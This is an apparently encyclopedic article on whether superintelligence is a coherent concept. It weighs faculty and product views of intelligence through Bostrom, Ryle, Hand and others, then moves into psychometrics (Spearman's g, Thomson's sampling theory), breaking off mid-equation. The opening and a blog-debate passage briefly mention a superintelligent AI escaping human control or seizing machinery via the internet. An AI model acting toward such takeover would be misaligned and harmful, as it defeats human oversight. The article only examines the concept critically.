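# Is intelligence a faculty or a product? The debate over whether superintelligence is a coherent concept

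## What is in dispute when people ask whether superintelligence makes sense?

A superintelligence is a mind, usually an imagined artificial one, whose intellectual abilities far exceed those of humans. The idea matters in philosophy and AI research mostly because of an argument that such a machine could escape human control and even cause human extinction. The debate described here is about whether the concept makes sense, a question that comes before whether anyone could build such a machine. "Far more intelligent than a human" sounds like "far heavier than a human", and some philosophers and AI researchers think the similarity is misleading. Weight is a single quantity that a body has whatever it is doing, and intelligence may not be a quantity of that kind.

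### The definitions of Good and Bostrom

The idea of superintelligence goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design still better ones. He also thought that its builders would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, and that they would probably make it in their "own image".

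The usual definition today comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all ...". This definition requires breadth. Bostrom's own examples of narrow superhuman ability, quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), are bats interpreting sonar, calculators doing arithmetic and chess programs playing chess, and none of these is close to being a superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, likewise excludes the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

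Good's definition is stricter than Bostrom's. It requires a machine to beat the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, so a machine would fail if even one person could match it at one activity. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows exceptions, and he compares the machine with humans in general. In a Gresham College lecture, the computer scientist Wilks (2019) quotes a looser wording from Bostrom, which describes intellects that do far better than "the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". This version makes the best minds the standard again but replaces "virtually all" with "many". Wilks reports that Bostrom concedes the vagueness.

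Despite these differences, Good and Bostrom both define their machine by what it does. Good writes of "activities" and Bostrom of "performance", and neither definition includes a theory of what inside the machine would produce the results. Bostrom calls his definition "noncommittal" about how a superintelligence works and whether it would have conscious experience, in a passage that the philosophers Müller and Cannon discuss in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They nevertheless think that writers on the subject usually start from general human intelligence and treat the "super" kind as "just more of the same". People who doubt the concept ask what a superintelligence would have more of.

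(A US executive order of 29 September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's name for all AI, as the law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, and this debate does not concern that use.)

### The faculty view and the product view

Suppose two pupils sit the same algebra exam and both get 80 per cent. Anna started learning algebra three weeks ago, working alone from a textbook. Ben has had a tutor twice a week for two years. Many people would call Anna more intelligent, despite the equal marks. They are crediting her with something she had before she knew any algebra, which let her learn it quickly and would presumably help her with chemistry too.

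On the faculty view, intelligence is an underlying capacity that a mind has before it learns particular things, and that causes good performance. On the product view, intelligence is the result of learning, and consists of accumulated skills, knowledge, habits and tools. Someone who holds the product view will say that Ben's tutor literally made him more intelligent, and that his 80 per cent is worth as much as Anna's. Anna's speed would also be a learned skill. She may have learned how to read a textbook, check her own working and persist with a hard problem years before she met the algebra teacher.

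Both views fit everything in the example, so it cannot settle the dispute, but they lead to different expectations about Anna. If she has a general faculty, she should be quick even at subjects far from anything she has practised, whereas if she has a stock of useful habits, her advantage should fade where those habits don't help.

The exam does not separate competence from learning ability. Competence is what a system (a pupil, an animal or a computer program) can do now. Learning ability is how well it can acquire abilities it lacks. Anna and Ben are equally competent in algebra, but Anna seems to have more learning ability. Psychologists make a similar distinction between crystallised intelligence, meaning accumulated knowledge and skill, and fluid intelligence, the capacity for flexible reasoning. Chilson and Schwitzgebel connect this distinction with one that the AI researcher François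 Chollet finds in his field, between success at particular tasks and adaptability to new ones. They count both as intelligence, and doubt that anyone can weigh one against the other except arbitrarily.

One can try to measure competence and learning ability in a pupil or a program. The faculty and product views are theories about what underlies those measurements, so the distinction between learning ability and competence is not the same as the distinction between faculty and product. A person can improve at learning by learning, and to that extent learning ability is also a product.

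Mixed views are common, probably more common than either pure view. Someone may hold that the ability to learn is the faculty and everything else is its product, in which case Ben got his mark with less of the faculty and more teaching. Others may hold that there are several faculties. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who holds that human beings come prepared for a number of specific intellectual operations but lack an all-purpose mechanism for handling information. On his view, people have plenty of built-in capacity, but there is no single capacity that a machine could have more of.

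Bostrom's definition takes no side here, but some of what he writes around it leans towards the faculty view. Bostrom (2009), a short essay also called *Superintelligence*, credits humanity's position on Earth to the ingenuity of our brains and suggests that brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. The later book opens with relatively minor changes in our ancestors' brains that led to a great leap in cognitive ability, and then to abstract thought, complex communication and the build-up of culture. A defender of the product view would reverse much of this order, since what an ingenious brain can do depends heavily on which inventions it has already absorbed. However, for a machine to match humans in general intelligence, Bostrom requires common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan. This requirement combines competence with learning ability,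 and a person could accept it while holding almost any theory of where that combination comes from.

What a superintelligence would be depends a good deal on whether intelligence is a faculty or a product. If the faculty view is right, a superintelligence would have much more of one general capacity, and it would become superhuman at chemistry, law and strategy once it turned to those subjects. If the product view is right, it would be a system that had somehow acquired superhuman skill in each of those subjects, and engineers would have no single capacity to increase.

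### Five claims that people run together

The faculty view is easy to treat as a package, to accept or refuse whole. Talk of superintelligence often runs together five claims, and it is possible to deny one of them and keep the rest:

1. There is such a thing as intelligence; the word picks out something real about minds.
2. Intelligence is one thing, and not a number of separate abilities that share a name.
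3. Intelligence causes performance: people and machines do well because they have it.
4. Intelligence puts minds in an order, from less intelligent to more.
5. Intelligence is open to amplification, so that someone could make a mind with far more of it than any human has.

Gross domestic product is a useful comparison for the third claim, the one about causes. GDP exists, economists rank countries by it, and it grows, but it doesn't cause bakers to bake bread. It is only the total of the bread and everything else produced. Someone who holds the product view can likewise treat intelligence as a total of skills, giving up the claim about causes but keeping those about existence, order and amplification. However, statisticians can add haircuts to steel because both have prices, and skills have none. Anyone who wants to add skill at chess to skill at consoling a friend needs some other way to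 weight them.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise this difficulty. They accept that intelligence exists and define it as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but they deny that it is one thing or that it puts minds in a single order. To get an order, they argue, one would have to divide the mental landscape into types of task, weight each type, score a system on all of them and combine the scores. One such model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, about as plausible, would give a very different number, and no fact would favour either model.

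They add that predictions of explosive growth depend on the fourth claim. A graph of an intelligence explosion plots intelligence against time, and without a linear order, intelligence cannot be plotted on an axis. This seems right about growth in a single quantity called intelligence, but it does not rule out a machine improving at a great many tasks at once, which may be all that some people mean by amplification.

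*On the Measure of a Model* (2025), which surveys work in neuroscience and cognitive science, also supports doubts about unity, suggesting that intelligence may be "a family of loosely related, context-sensitive abilities". If so, the first claim can still be true, because a family of abilities still exists, but it is weaker than it looked, and a machine that acquired one of these abilities would not automatically have the others.

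A sceptic can also fully accept that intelligence is a faculty without accepting that it can be amplified far beyond the human level. Adult height is a single real quantity that explains who can reach the top shelf and puts people in an exact order, but no one concludes that a person could be ten metres tall. Intelligence might likewise have a ceiling not far above the cleverest people, so the faculty view alone does not guarantee that superintelligence is possible.

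Read literally, Bostrom's definition commits him to little of this list. It requires only comparisons of performance in each domain, with no reference to a unified capacity or a cause. But his forecasts also depend on some version of the fourth claim, because they describe intelligence as having levels. In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he describes a machine that starts far below the human baseline, reaches it, then matches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and finally attains a level "vastly greater" than that.

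### "Incoherent", "undefined" and "impossible"

Critics of superintelligence do not all bring the same charge, and evidence that would answer one charge can be irrelevant to another.

To call superintelligence incoherent is to say that nothing could fit the description, because the description contradicts itself or assumes something false. For example, "a place a hundred miles north of the North Pole" falsely assumes that north continues past the Pole, even though "further north" makes sense in Norway. Similarly, a critic may grant that "more intelligent" makes sense when comparing schoolchildren but hold that it stops making sense somewhere beyond the human range.

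Someone who calls superintelligence impossible, in the ordinary sense, is making a claim about the world. People can tell that physics forbids a perpetual motion machine because they know what one would be. Anything incoherent is also impossible, but not everything impossible is incoherent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't say that a system that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual tasks is either one. They think it is much less likely than a system with superhuman strengths and lasting gaps, and they could not judge its likelihood unless the description meant something.

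The most common complaint is that "superintelligence" is undefined, though critics make it most often about a related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the popularity of "AGI" creates a false impression of agreement. They list eight notions of generality used in machine learning alone, from the variety of tasks a system performs to the variety of data it takes in, and say that similar disagreements affect "superintelligence". They also quote Mueller, who calls AGI "a meaningless concept". That claim goes well beyond their own evidence, which shows that people mean different things by the term. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to pursuing AGI as though everyone had agreed on it, but they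 say that a contested topic is not inherently a problem.

Aguilera Briones (2026) shows the practical effect of this disagreement in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, which examines the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim holds if the measure is task performance. It fails if the measure is a profile of mental abilities like those psychologists draw up, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. Aguilera Briones argues that these are different quantities, not rival estimates of one. Each may still be coherent, so until someone chooses among them, two people can argue indefinitely about whether AGI has arrived and both be right.

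Vagueness is a still milder defect. In Bostrom's definition, "greatly", "virtually all" and "of interest" are imprecise, and one may fairly ask whose interest counts. But a vague term can still apply to real things, as "beard" does even though no exact number of hairs separates a beard from stubble. A machine that outdid every living expert at every intellectual task anyone could name would count as superintelligent however those words were read.

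Bostrom separates two of these complaints when he reports what AI specialists expected. Some were confident that human-level machine intelligence would never arrive, while other interviewees felt that the notion of a "human level" was ill-defined or misleading. A working machine would refute the first group, but the second could still ask in what sense its level was human.

Of the three charges, incoherence depends most on the dispute between the faculty view and the product view. If "superintelligence" means a vast amount of a single underlying capacity, and minds have no such capacity, then the term is incoherent, as "the place beyond the Pole" is. If it means only performance far above human level in nearly every domain, the term is coherent even if the product view is entirely correct, and whether or not anyone ever builds such a system.

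## Does calling someone intelligent explain what they do?

The faculty view and the product view differ most sharply about causes. On the faculty view, Anna did well in algebra because she is intelligent, in the same sense that a bridge falls because a bolt has sheared. On the product view, her skill at algebra is part of her intelligence, so her intelligence can hardly have produced it. Philosophers distrusted explanations that appeal to a faculty long before anyone applied them to machines.

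### Locke, Molière and the power of opium

In Molière's last play, *Le Malade imaginaire* (1673), a candidate in a mock medical examination is asked why opium puts people to sleep. He answers in comic Latin that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep, and the examiners applaud. John Locke made a similar but serious complaint in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). He wrote that people who asked what digests our food were content to hear that the digestive faculty does it, and that philosophers likewise held that the understanding understands and the will commands. But a faculty is only an ability, so the first answer amounts to saying that "the ability to digest, digested". Locke accepted that people have abilities but objected to treating them as agents inside the person, because anyone who did so would also need a walking faculty and a dancing faculty.

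"She solved it because she is intelligent" is empty in the same way if "intelligent" only means "able to solve problems like that one". Even then, the explanation may convey a little. The candidate's answer at least implies that the opium, rather than the late hour, sent the patient to sleep. Likewise, someone who credits Anna's intelligence is denying that she copied or guessed the answer.

An independent measure would make the explanation more informative. If the only sign of Anna's intelligence is that she solved this problem, the explanation goes in a circle, and a judgement that her chemistry teacher made last year would break it. Such independence can be hard to get. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, repeat an old charge that psychologists can validate intelligence tests only by reference to intelligence tests. However, test scores also go with schooling,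 income and performance at work, as Curry (2021), in *Street Smarts*, notes, and a forecast about someone's job is more than a restatement of their score. (Whether g, the statistical factor that summarises how test scores go together, is itself a cause is a further question.)

A mechanism would explain more. Chemists eventually isolated morphine from opium, and pharmacologists found the receptors in the nervous system on which it acts, so "dormitive virtue" did refer to something real. Psychologists have proposed mechanisms for intelligence too, such as mental speed and working memory capacity.

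The explanation can also be justified by predicting results on new tasks. If "Anna is intelligent" implies that she will learn organic chemistry faster than Ben, the claim goes beyond her algebra mark and could turn out to be false. Prediction matters most for superintelligence, because many people have expectations about what such a machine would do, but nobody can test or take apart a machine that does not exist yet.

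### Ryle on doing things intelligently

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought it a mistake to look for something behind the performance. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he attacked the "intellectualist legend" that the mind's main business is finding answers to questions, and that an action is intelligent only if theorising guides it. Ryle replied that people judge a boxer's cleverness by how he fights, whether or not he plans his moves first, and that they judge surgeons, poets and salesmen the same way. He called a man who theorises brilliantly about boxing but fights badly "a Hamlet of the ring". On this account "intelligent" works much like an adverb, describing how someone does something.

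Ryle still left room for a modest kind of explanation. We can say that a window broke because a stone hit it, and also that it broke because glass is brittle. The second statement means that glass tends to shatter when hit, and does not name a hidden event alongside the stone's impact. "Anna solved it because she is intelligent" could work in the same way, by identifying the solution as typical of her and not a fluke. For that explanation to hold, there must be a pattern in what she does, but she need not have a faculty that produces it.

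Ryle also held that there are as many kinds of intelligence as kinds of activity, which makes it hard to say how much intelligence a person has. Teaching notes from the University of the West Indies quote his comparison of this question with asking how much efficiency there is in British Railways. We can compare this year's trains with last year's, or with Belgian trains, for punctuality, accidents and the legibility of the timetables, but these comparisons do not add up to "a stock or pool" whose size anyone could state.

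A machine could therefore be far more intelligent than any human in the sense that it was far better at boxing, surgery, writing verse, selling insurance and the other activities. Ryle could accept that description and most of Bostrom's definition, but not the claim that the machine was a thousand times more intelligent overall.

The University of the West Indies notes question whether Ryle's point about adverbs rules out a general account of intelligence. A quick marathon takes much longer than a slow 1,000 metres, yet "quick" means the same thing in both cases, roughly "in less time than is normal for that activity". The notes favour a similar account of intelligence from the philosopher Schwartz, in which acting intelligently means using one's skills effectively and efficiently, with a flexible plan. An intelligent person tends to act this way across many activities, as a prudent person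 tends to act prudently. This is a good reply to the claim that the kinds of intelligence have little in common, but it does not show how to combine them into a total, because someone would still have to decide how much weight to give a quick marathon relative to a quick crossword.

### Hand on aptitude for theorising

Hand (2007), in *The concept of intelligence*, argues that Ryle confused intelligence with competence. We naturally ask what a competent person is competent at, but it would be odd to ask what an intelligent person is intelligent at. Competence also doesn't depend on how a person acquired it. Someone who masters a skill only after unusually long and painful instruction has not shown much intelligence by doing so, while a child's first attempts at calculus may show a great deal of it before she can do calculus properly. And if intelligence were competence, every beginner would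 be stupid, but a person who has never learned chess is merely unable to play it.

For Hand, intelligence is an aptitude, or how easily someone acquires competences. It is a general aptitude for activities that depend heavily on theorising, a term he uses broadly to cover plans, strategies, arguments, histories, proofs and excuses. Just as a musical person makes quick progress on whatever instrument she takes up, an intelligent person makes quick progress in history, medicine or chess. Hand leaves open whether nature or upbringing produces the aptitude. Someone who holds the product view could therefore agree with him that intelligence is the ability to learn, provided that this ability is itself learned.

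Hand's account avoids the emptiness of the answer Molière's candidate gave because the aptitude it describes is general. If an aptitude is ease of learning, then "Anna learned algebra easily because she has an aptitude for it" adds no information. Calling her intelligent also implies something about how easily she learns history and chess. Hand accepts the risk of relying on a general aptitude. If people had only separate aptitudes for mathematics, chess and medicine, he writes, the word "intelligence" would have a meaning but would apply to nobody.

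Hand's evidence that the term does apply to some people is everyday experience of schools, where certain pupils find nearly all academic subjects easy. This is reasonable evidence of a pattern but weak evidence about its cause, since the same pupils may share good early reading, confident parents and a quiet place to work. Hand also grants that some people's aptitudes are so mixed that placing them on a scale of high, medium and low intelligence would be impossible or artificial. A machine with a mixed profile might not fit on the scale either.

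If Hand is right, a mind far more intelligent than any human would be one that learned theory-heavy activities far more easily than people do. A machine that outperformed every expert, but needed vastly more instruction than any of them, would be extremely competent without being especially intelligent. Great intelligence also might not make a machine more competent than people. Hand writes that aptitudes determine how hard it is for us to acquire a competence, not which competences we can acquire, although he allows that some activities may be too complex for people who lack the aptitude. A mind with an enormous aptitude for theorising might therefore learn in an afternoon what takes a person ten years, and end up about as good at it as the person. It would surpass people only if some activities, or levels of skill, are too difficult for anyone with human aptitudes.

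### Howe's "abstract noun"

The psychologist Michael Howe doubted that intelligence explains even the ordinary differences between people. Howe (1998) writes in *Can IQ change?* that intelligence may be "simply an abstract noun describing the state of being intelligent", or it may be an inherent and largely fixed quality that causes people to be intelligent to varying degrees. He prefers the first view. According to the publisher's summary of *IQ in Question*, he accepts that IQ is real but blames poor science and faulty reasoning for the idea that such a quality causes people's different abilities.

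Howe's main evidence in the article is that IQ scores can rise substantially when children's circumstances change. He suggests that if IQ is no harder to alter than skills everyone agrees are learned, the capabilities the tests measure may not be especially fundamental. He says only that malleability would be consistent with this conclusion, and he is right to be cautious. Evidence of change counts against a fixed faculty, but a learned capacity can still be a cause. Muscular strength, for example, grows with training and still explains why people can lift heavy things.

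If intelligence is only a description, "superintelligent" could accurately describe a machine that had already done astonishing things in nearly every field, but it could not explain why the machine did them. Someone predicting such feats would need to cite something else, such as the machine's training, memory or methods.

### Which performances count?

Ryle's boxer and Hand's pupil suggest very different ideas of which activities show intelligence. In *Intelligence Socialism*, Pavese names the two sides. "Elitism" is the view that theoretical or intellectual skills, such as mathematics and chess, have a privileged connection with intelligence. "Socialism" is the view that these skills do not differ in principle from practical, embodied ones such as carpentry or football. Pavese counts Ryle as a socialist and Hand as an elitist, and defends socialism herself.

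She first takes intelligence in a thin sense, as a feature of behaviour, and argues that all skilful behaviour is intelligent in this sense simply because it is skilful. (By a skill she means an area of learned expertise, so wiggling a thumb does not count.) She then appeals to the principle that similar effects have similar causes to argue that the mental processes behind carpentry deserve to be called intelligent as much as those behind mathematics. This second step is riskier, because a pocket calculator and a schoolchild can produce the same sums by very different means.

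Ordinary English usage supports Hand's view. Pavese observes that people readily infer that a maths genius is a genius, but are much less willing to infer that a soccer genius is one. When she searched Google, "manual dexterity" returned 5.4 million results and "manual intelligence" fewer than 80,000. She takes such facts to show how widespread elitism is, not that it is true. If she is right that elitism is false, a superintelligence would need a wider range of skills. A program that surpassed every mathematician and lawyer but could not plane a door or play the violin would have surpassed humans in only part of what makes them intelligent.

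Curry thinks the answer depends on who makes the judgement. He discusses a study of children in Usenge, Kenya, by the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko. More than 95 per cent of the children there suffer from parasite-borne illnesses, and they treat themselves and others with herbal medicines. The researchers found no correlation between children's skill with these remedies and their scores for fluid intelligence. Children who were better with the remedies tended to do worse on a test of English vocabulary, which was meant to measure crystallised intelligence. Many local families put little value on Western schooling, and some people refuse to take bookish children as apprentices. A neighbour might explain a girl's constant reading by saying that she always seemed a bit dull.

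On Curry's account, intelligent people are those who do better than others at the intellectual problems that "an interpreter deems worth solving". The interpreter is whoever is judging. When people in Usenge or Boston call someone intelligent, they are comparing that person with others on the problems they themselves care about. They can use the word to predict who will do well, but they are not speculating about mechanisms in the brain.

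It follows that a machine could be far more intelligent than any human by one community's standards and unimpressive by another's. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" allows this, because it doesn't specify whose interests count. But superintelligence is still possible under Curry's relativism. If a machine were far better than everyone at every problem that any community thought worth solving, all the interpreters would agree that it was superintelligent, each by their own standards.

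### Intelligence as a thick concept

Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates. "Cruel" is a standard example. Someone who calls a remark cruel tells us roughly what kind of remark it was and condemns it. By contrast, "loud" mostly describes and "bad" mostly evaluates.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that intelligence is a thick concept, like health and well-being. To call behaviour intelligent is to classify it and also to treat it as desirable. Anyone who defines or measures intelligence therefore has to make value judgements, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find such judgements throughout definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work", which gives other work less weight. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework for grading AI systems, leaves out physical tasks without explaining why. By contrast, a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak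 requires a machine to enter an average American home and make coffee.

Intelligence can still explain things even if all this is true. "Brave" is also thick, and "she went back into the burning house because she is brave" is a good explanation if she has been brave before. The evaluation also doesn't make it senseless to call a machine far more intelligent than us. People use their values to decide which tasks belong on the list, but once the list exists, whether a machine does those tasks better than people do is a matter of fact. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have a strong case against anyone who hopes to settle the list by engineering alone.

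In *Education without intelligence*, Gatley (2025) raises a more practical worry about the evaluative side of the concept. She concludes that teachers should avoid "intelligence" much as they already avoid "stupid". She argues that low scores on intelligence tests hurt pupils' self-esteem and close off opportunities, and that the tests partly track social advantage. Hand's gentler concept relies on teachers' observations, so it would let in teachers' prejudices. Schools could instead ask how competent a pupil is at a particular task. A would-be medical student who is told that she did badly in a science test can discuss why, and what help she needs, but there is much less to discuss if she is told that she lacks the underlying ability.

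Gatley borrows from Ryle without redefining "intelligent". She reads him as showing that competence matters more than general ability, which lets her accept Hand's account of the word's ordinary meaning. Her argument is about harm in schools, and she makes no claim about other uses of the concept. She even objects to one proposed replacement, which treats intelligence as a property of communities, because we could not then discuss whether a chimpanzee is more intelligent than a cow.

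Still, Gatley's proposal can be applied to superintelligence. Without the word "intelligence", the idea is of a machine far more competent than any person at chemistry, law, strategy and nearly everything else. Bostrom's definition hardly changes, because it is about performance, but we lose an easy way to talk about tasks the machine has never attempted. Gatley faces the same difficulty with medical applicants, who have not yet practised medicine, and answers that universities can look at their exams in relevant subjects. That works only if being good at those subjects helps predict how good a person will be at medicine, and people who call an applicant intelligent are usually making a broader guess of the same kind.

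### "Intelligence" and "magic" in arguments about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI known for arguing that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, has raised the problem of empty explanation himself. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) asks what he expects to see when he believes that the chess champion Garry Kasparov is highly intelligent at chess. He answers that he expects Kasparov to win. Without that prediction, the belief might seem to express only ignorance, because he is too weak a player to predict Kasparov's moves any better than those of a lesser grandmaster.

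A blogger writing as XiXiDu thought that people worried about AI often failed to meet this standard. *The Futility of Intelligence* (XiXiDu, 2012) adapts an essay in which Yudkowsky criticised people who explain things by calling them "emergent", and applies the same criticism to the word "intelligence". XiXiDu suggests replacing the word with "magic" and checking whether anything is lost. The claim that superhuman intelligence could use the internet to get control of physical machinery becomes the claim that superhuman magic could do so, and the reader learns nothing from either version about how it would happen.

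In reply, another blogger, Yvain, compared "intelligent" with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it is fast is informative, since it might have won through a head start. Saying that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent similarly rules out luck, greater numbers and better weapons. In Yvain's view, an explanation is empty only if it refers to something on the same level as what it is supposed to explain. XiXiDu's follow-up, *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'*, concedes that the word has some explanatory power, but compares its use in discussions of AI risk with *Star Trek* scripts in which the crew "tech the tech" whenever the plot requires a solution.

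Yvain's reply seems right about Lee, who had a record. Yudkowsky's prediction likewise depends on Kasparov's record. The same reasoning is weaker for a machine that nobody has built, working on problems that nobody has set it, because calling that machine intelligent also implies that its ability extends to different kinds of problems. Another commenter in the same discussion illustrated this with a general who wins four evenly matched battles in a row. One general in sixteen would do that by luck. Even if this one is skilled, his skill may be confined to battles, and we can't tell from four victories how he would do as president.

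Yvain answered that some generality is obvious. A dog would be terrible at generalship, chess, mathematics, politics and cooking, and reading Clausewitz's *On War* to it would not help. He expected the pattern to continue above the human average, so that a mind far beyond ours would beat us at chess for the same reason that we beat dogs. The commenter objected that the evidence linking IQ with success comes mostly from the middle of the human range, and imagined a visitor from another Earth with twice our working memory and a lifespan of 140 years. The visitor might take over the world, or might flirt with left-wing causes, get arrested when a rally turned into a riot, and disappear from the news.

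## Do correlated test scores reveal a single mental capacity?

Psychologists have studied for more than a century whether people who are good at one kind of problem are good at others. If a few hundred people take a vocabulary test, an arithmetic test and a set of puzzles about shapes, those who do well on one tend to do well on the rest. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and hardly anyone disputes it. A single capacity behind all the tests, as the faculty view proposes, would explain the pattern, but so would several other arrangements, some of which include no such capacity.

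### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published *General Intelligence*, which compared schoolchildren's marks with their musical talent and ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. He measured agreement with the correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of scores match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. At one preparatory school, marks in Classics and French correlated at 0.83. The weakest correlation, between music and telling tones apart, was still 0.40.

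Spearman also noticed a pattern in the sizes of the correlations. Classics correlated at 0.66 with telling tones apart and at 0.63 with music, while English correlated at 0.54 and 0.51, so the Classics figure was about 1.2 times the English one in both cases. A single common factor would produce such steady ratios. If each subject depends partly on a shared factor and partly on something peculiar to itself, the correlation between two subjects is the product of their loadings, which are their correlations with the shared factor. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, for example, give a correlation of 0.56. When Classics and English are each compared with a third subject, the third subject's loading cancels out, so the ratio is the same whichever subject is used. Other ratios in Spearman's table are less tidy, but he was surprised that they did not vary more.

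Factor analysis, the statistical method that grew out of this work, looks for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that would reproduce a table of correlations. The general factor, g, is the one on which all the tests load. According to the philosopher Serpico (2018), in *What kind of kind is intelligence?*, g accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in test scores. He adds that psychologists use "g" both for this fairly uncontroversial statistical summary and for a controversial general mental ability that is supposed to explain it.

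In 1904 Spearman wrote of a common function "or group of functions" and left its nature for later research, but he made a stronger claim about its reach. After correcting for measurement error, he concluded that whatever the various signs of intelligence had in common was identical to whatever the senses had in common, with a correlation of almost exactly 1. This result came from two schools, one of which supplied only 24 children. Later studies found a much weaker connection. Sternberg and Kaufman's review *Human Abilities* (1998) reports a correlation of about 0.4 between IQ and a task in which people judge which of two briefly shown lines is longer.

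### Mental energy

In *The Abilities of Man* (1927), Spearman proposed that g was the amount of a general mental energy. He suggested that each kind of task also had its own "engine", probably a particular system of nerve cells, and that the efficiency of these engines explained why a person does better at some tasks than at others.

Much of Spearman's evidence concerned competition between activities in one mind, which he took to mean that they draw on a common supply. The researcher Lehmann had people pull repeatedly against a measuring device while they did arithmetic. The arithmetic reduced the expected pull from 53.9 units to 42.4 in one experiment and from 34.5 to 27.5 in another, a loss of about a fifth each time. Lehmann found that the same law governed water flowing through several pipes from one reservoir.

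Lehmann's result is weak support for treating g as energy, because it describes what happens when one person does two things at once, whereas g describes how people differ from one another. If everyone had the same limited supply of energy, doing arithmetic would still weaken their pull, but the supply would explain none of the differences in their marks. Spearman allowed anyone who disliked the hypothesis to say only that minds behave "as if" such an energy existed.

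### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

A test score also reflects what a person has already learned. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, who devised the first intelligence test in 1905, recognized this problem. They defined intelligence as a natural faculty of judgement and tried to distinguish it from learned skills, as Akbay recounts in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*.

The psychologist Raymond Cattell built this distinction into the theory of factors in the 1940s, when he divided Spearman's g into fluid and crystallised intelligence. On his account, people apply their fluid ability to reason to whatever their families and schools offer them to learn, and crystallised ability is the result. *More than just 1 g* stresses how much culture affects the knowledge that tests of crystallised ability measure. Many psychologists now use a model named after Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll,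 which usually puts g at the top and groups of similar abilities, including the fluid and crystallised ones, below it.

Cattell thus made room for both sides of the present dispute, with fluid ability as the faculty and crystallised ability as the product. But a test of fluid ability still measures what someone can do on the day, and a girl who has spent years on puzzle books may do well at unfamiliar puzzles partly because of that practice. Sternberg and Kaufman explain that the psychologist Donald Hebb distinguished Intelligence A, which was innate potential; Intelligence B, which was how the brain works after the development it has had; and Intelligence C, which was what the tests measure. Nobody can measure A directly, because a child old enough to take a test has already developed a good deal.

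### Thomson's dice

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's pattern could appear even when no factor was common to all the tests. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), he used dice to simulate boys' scores on ten imaginary tests. Each score was the total shown by a particular set of dice. Some dice counted towards several tests, but none counted towards more than five. Two of the tests, for example, used 20 and 21 dice and had five in common, which gives an expected correlation of 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24. Thomson and his students threw 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary boys, and the scores passed Spearman's own statistical check for a general factor.

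Thomson had chosen the overlaps to get this result, as he acknowledged, so the dice show only that Spearman's check could indicate a general ability where there was none. He said that general ability might still exist. However, his later sampling theory does not depend on carefully chosen overlaps. In *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, Thomson (1951) supposes that the mind contains very many small elements, which he calls bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them.

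Imagine 1,000 elements, each of which works better in some people than in others, independently of the rest. A vocabulary test draws on half of them, which is 500, and an arithmetic test draws on 40 per cent, which is 400. If the draws are random, the arithmetic test will include about 40 per cent of the elements in the vocabulary test, so the two will share about 200. If every element counts equally, the correlation is the number shared divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

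200/√(500 × 400) ≈ 0.45

If two tests draw on shares p₁ and p₂ of the mind's elements, their correlation is √(p₁ × p₂), however many elements the mind has.

This equals √p₁ times √p₂, which is the form of Spearman's model, with the square root of each test's share as its loading. A third test that drew on 30 per cent of the elements would correlate at about 0.39 with vocabulary and 0.35 with arithmetic. However many tests one adds, the expected correlations fit a single factor perfectly, and with enough elements the actual ones will come very close. Yet no element need be common to all the tests. If ten tests each drew on 40 per cent of the 1,000 elements, any two of them would correlate at about 0.4, but all ten would probably have no element in common.

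On this theory, people still differ in general ability. Thomson held that some have many bonds and others few, through heredity, education or both. Someone with a high g has more or better bonds overall, so g is a total, like gross domestic product, and the individual bonds produce the test performance.

Spearman objected that a correlation as high as 0.75 would require both tests to use most of the mind. Thomson answered that two similar tests might sample the same region of it. Willerman and Bailey (1987), in *A note on Thomson's sampling theory for correlations among mental tests*, judged the theory probably wrong, on evidence that at least some verbal abilities are anatomically or functionally independent of others. Such independence counts against a single well-mixed pool of elements, but the correlations still don't establish a common capacity, because tests that draw on overlapping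 elements could produce them too. *Measuring mental capacity* fits a modern version of Thomson's model to test scores and finds it statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two models imply radically different things about how the brain works.

### Abilities that help each other grow

Neither Spearman's model nor Thomson's requires abilities to affect one another as a child grows up. In 2006 van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that tests correlate because mental processes help each other develop. A child who knows more words finds reading easier, for example, and picks up more words by reading. They call this mutualism, a term that biologists use for species that benefit each other. For two abilities, the growth of the first is

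dx₁/dt = a₁x₁(1 − x₁/K₁) + a₁m x₁x₂/K₁

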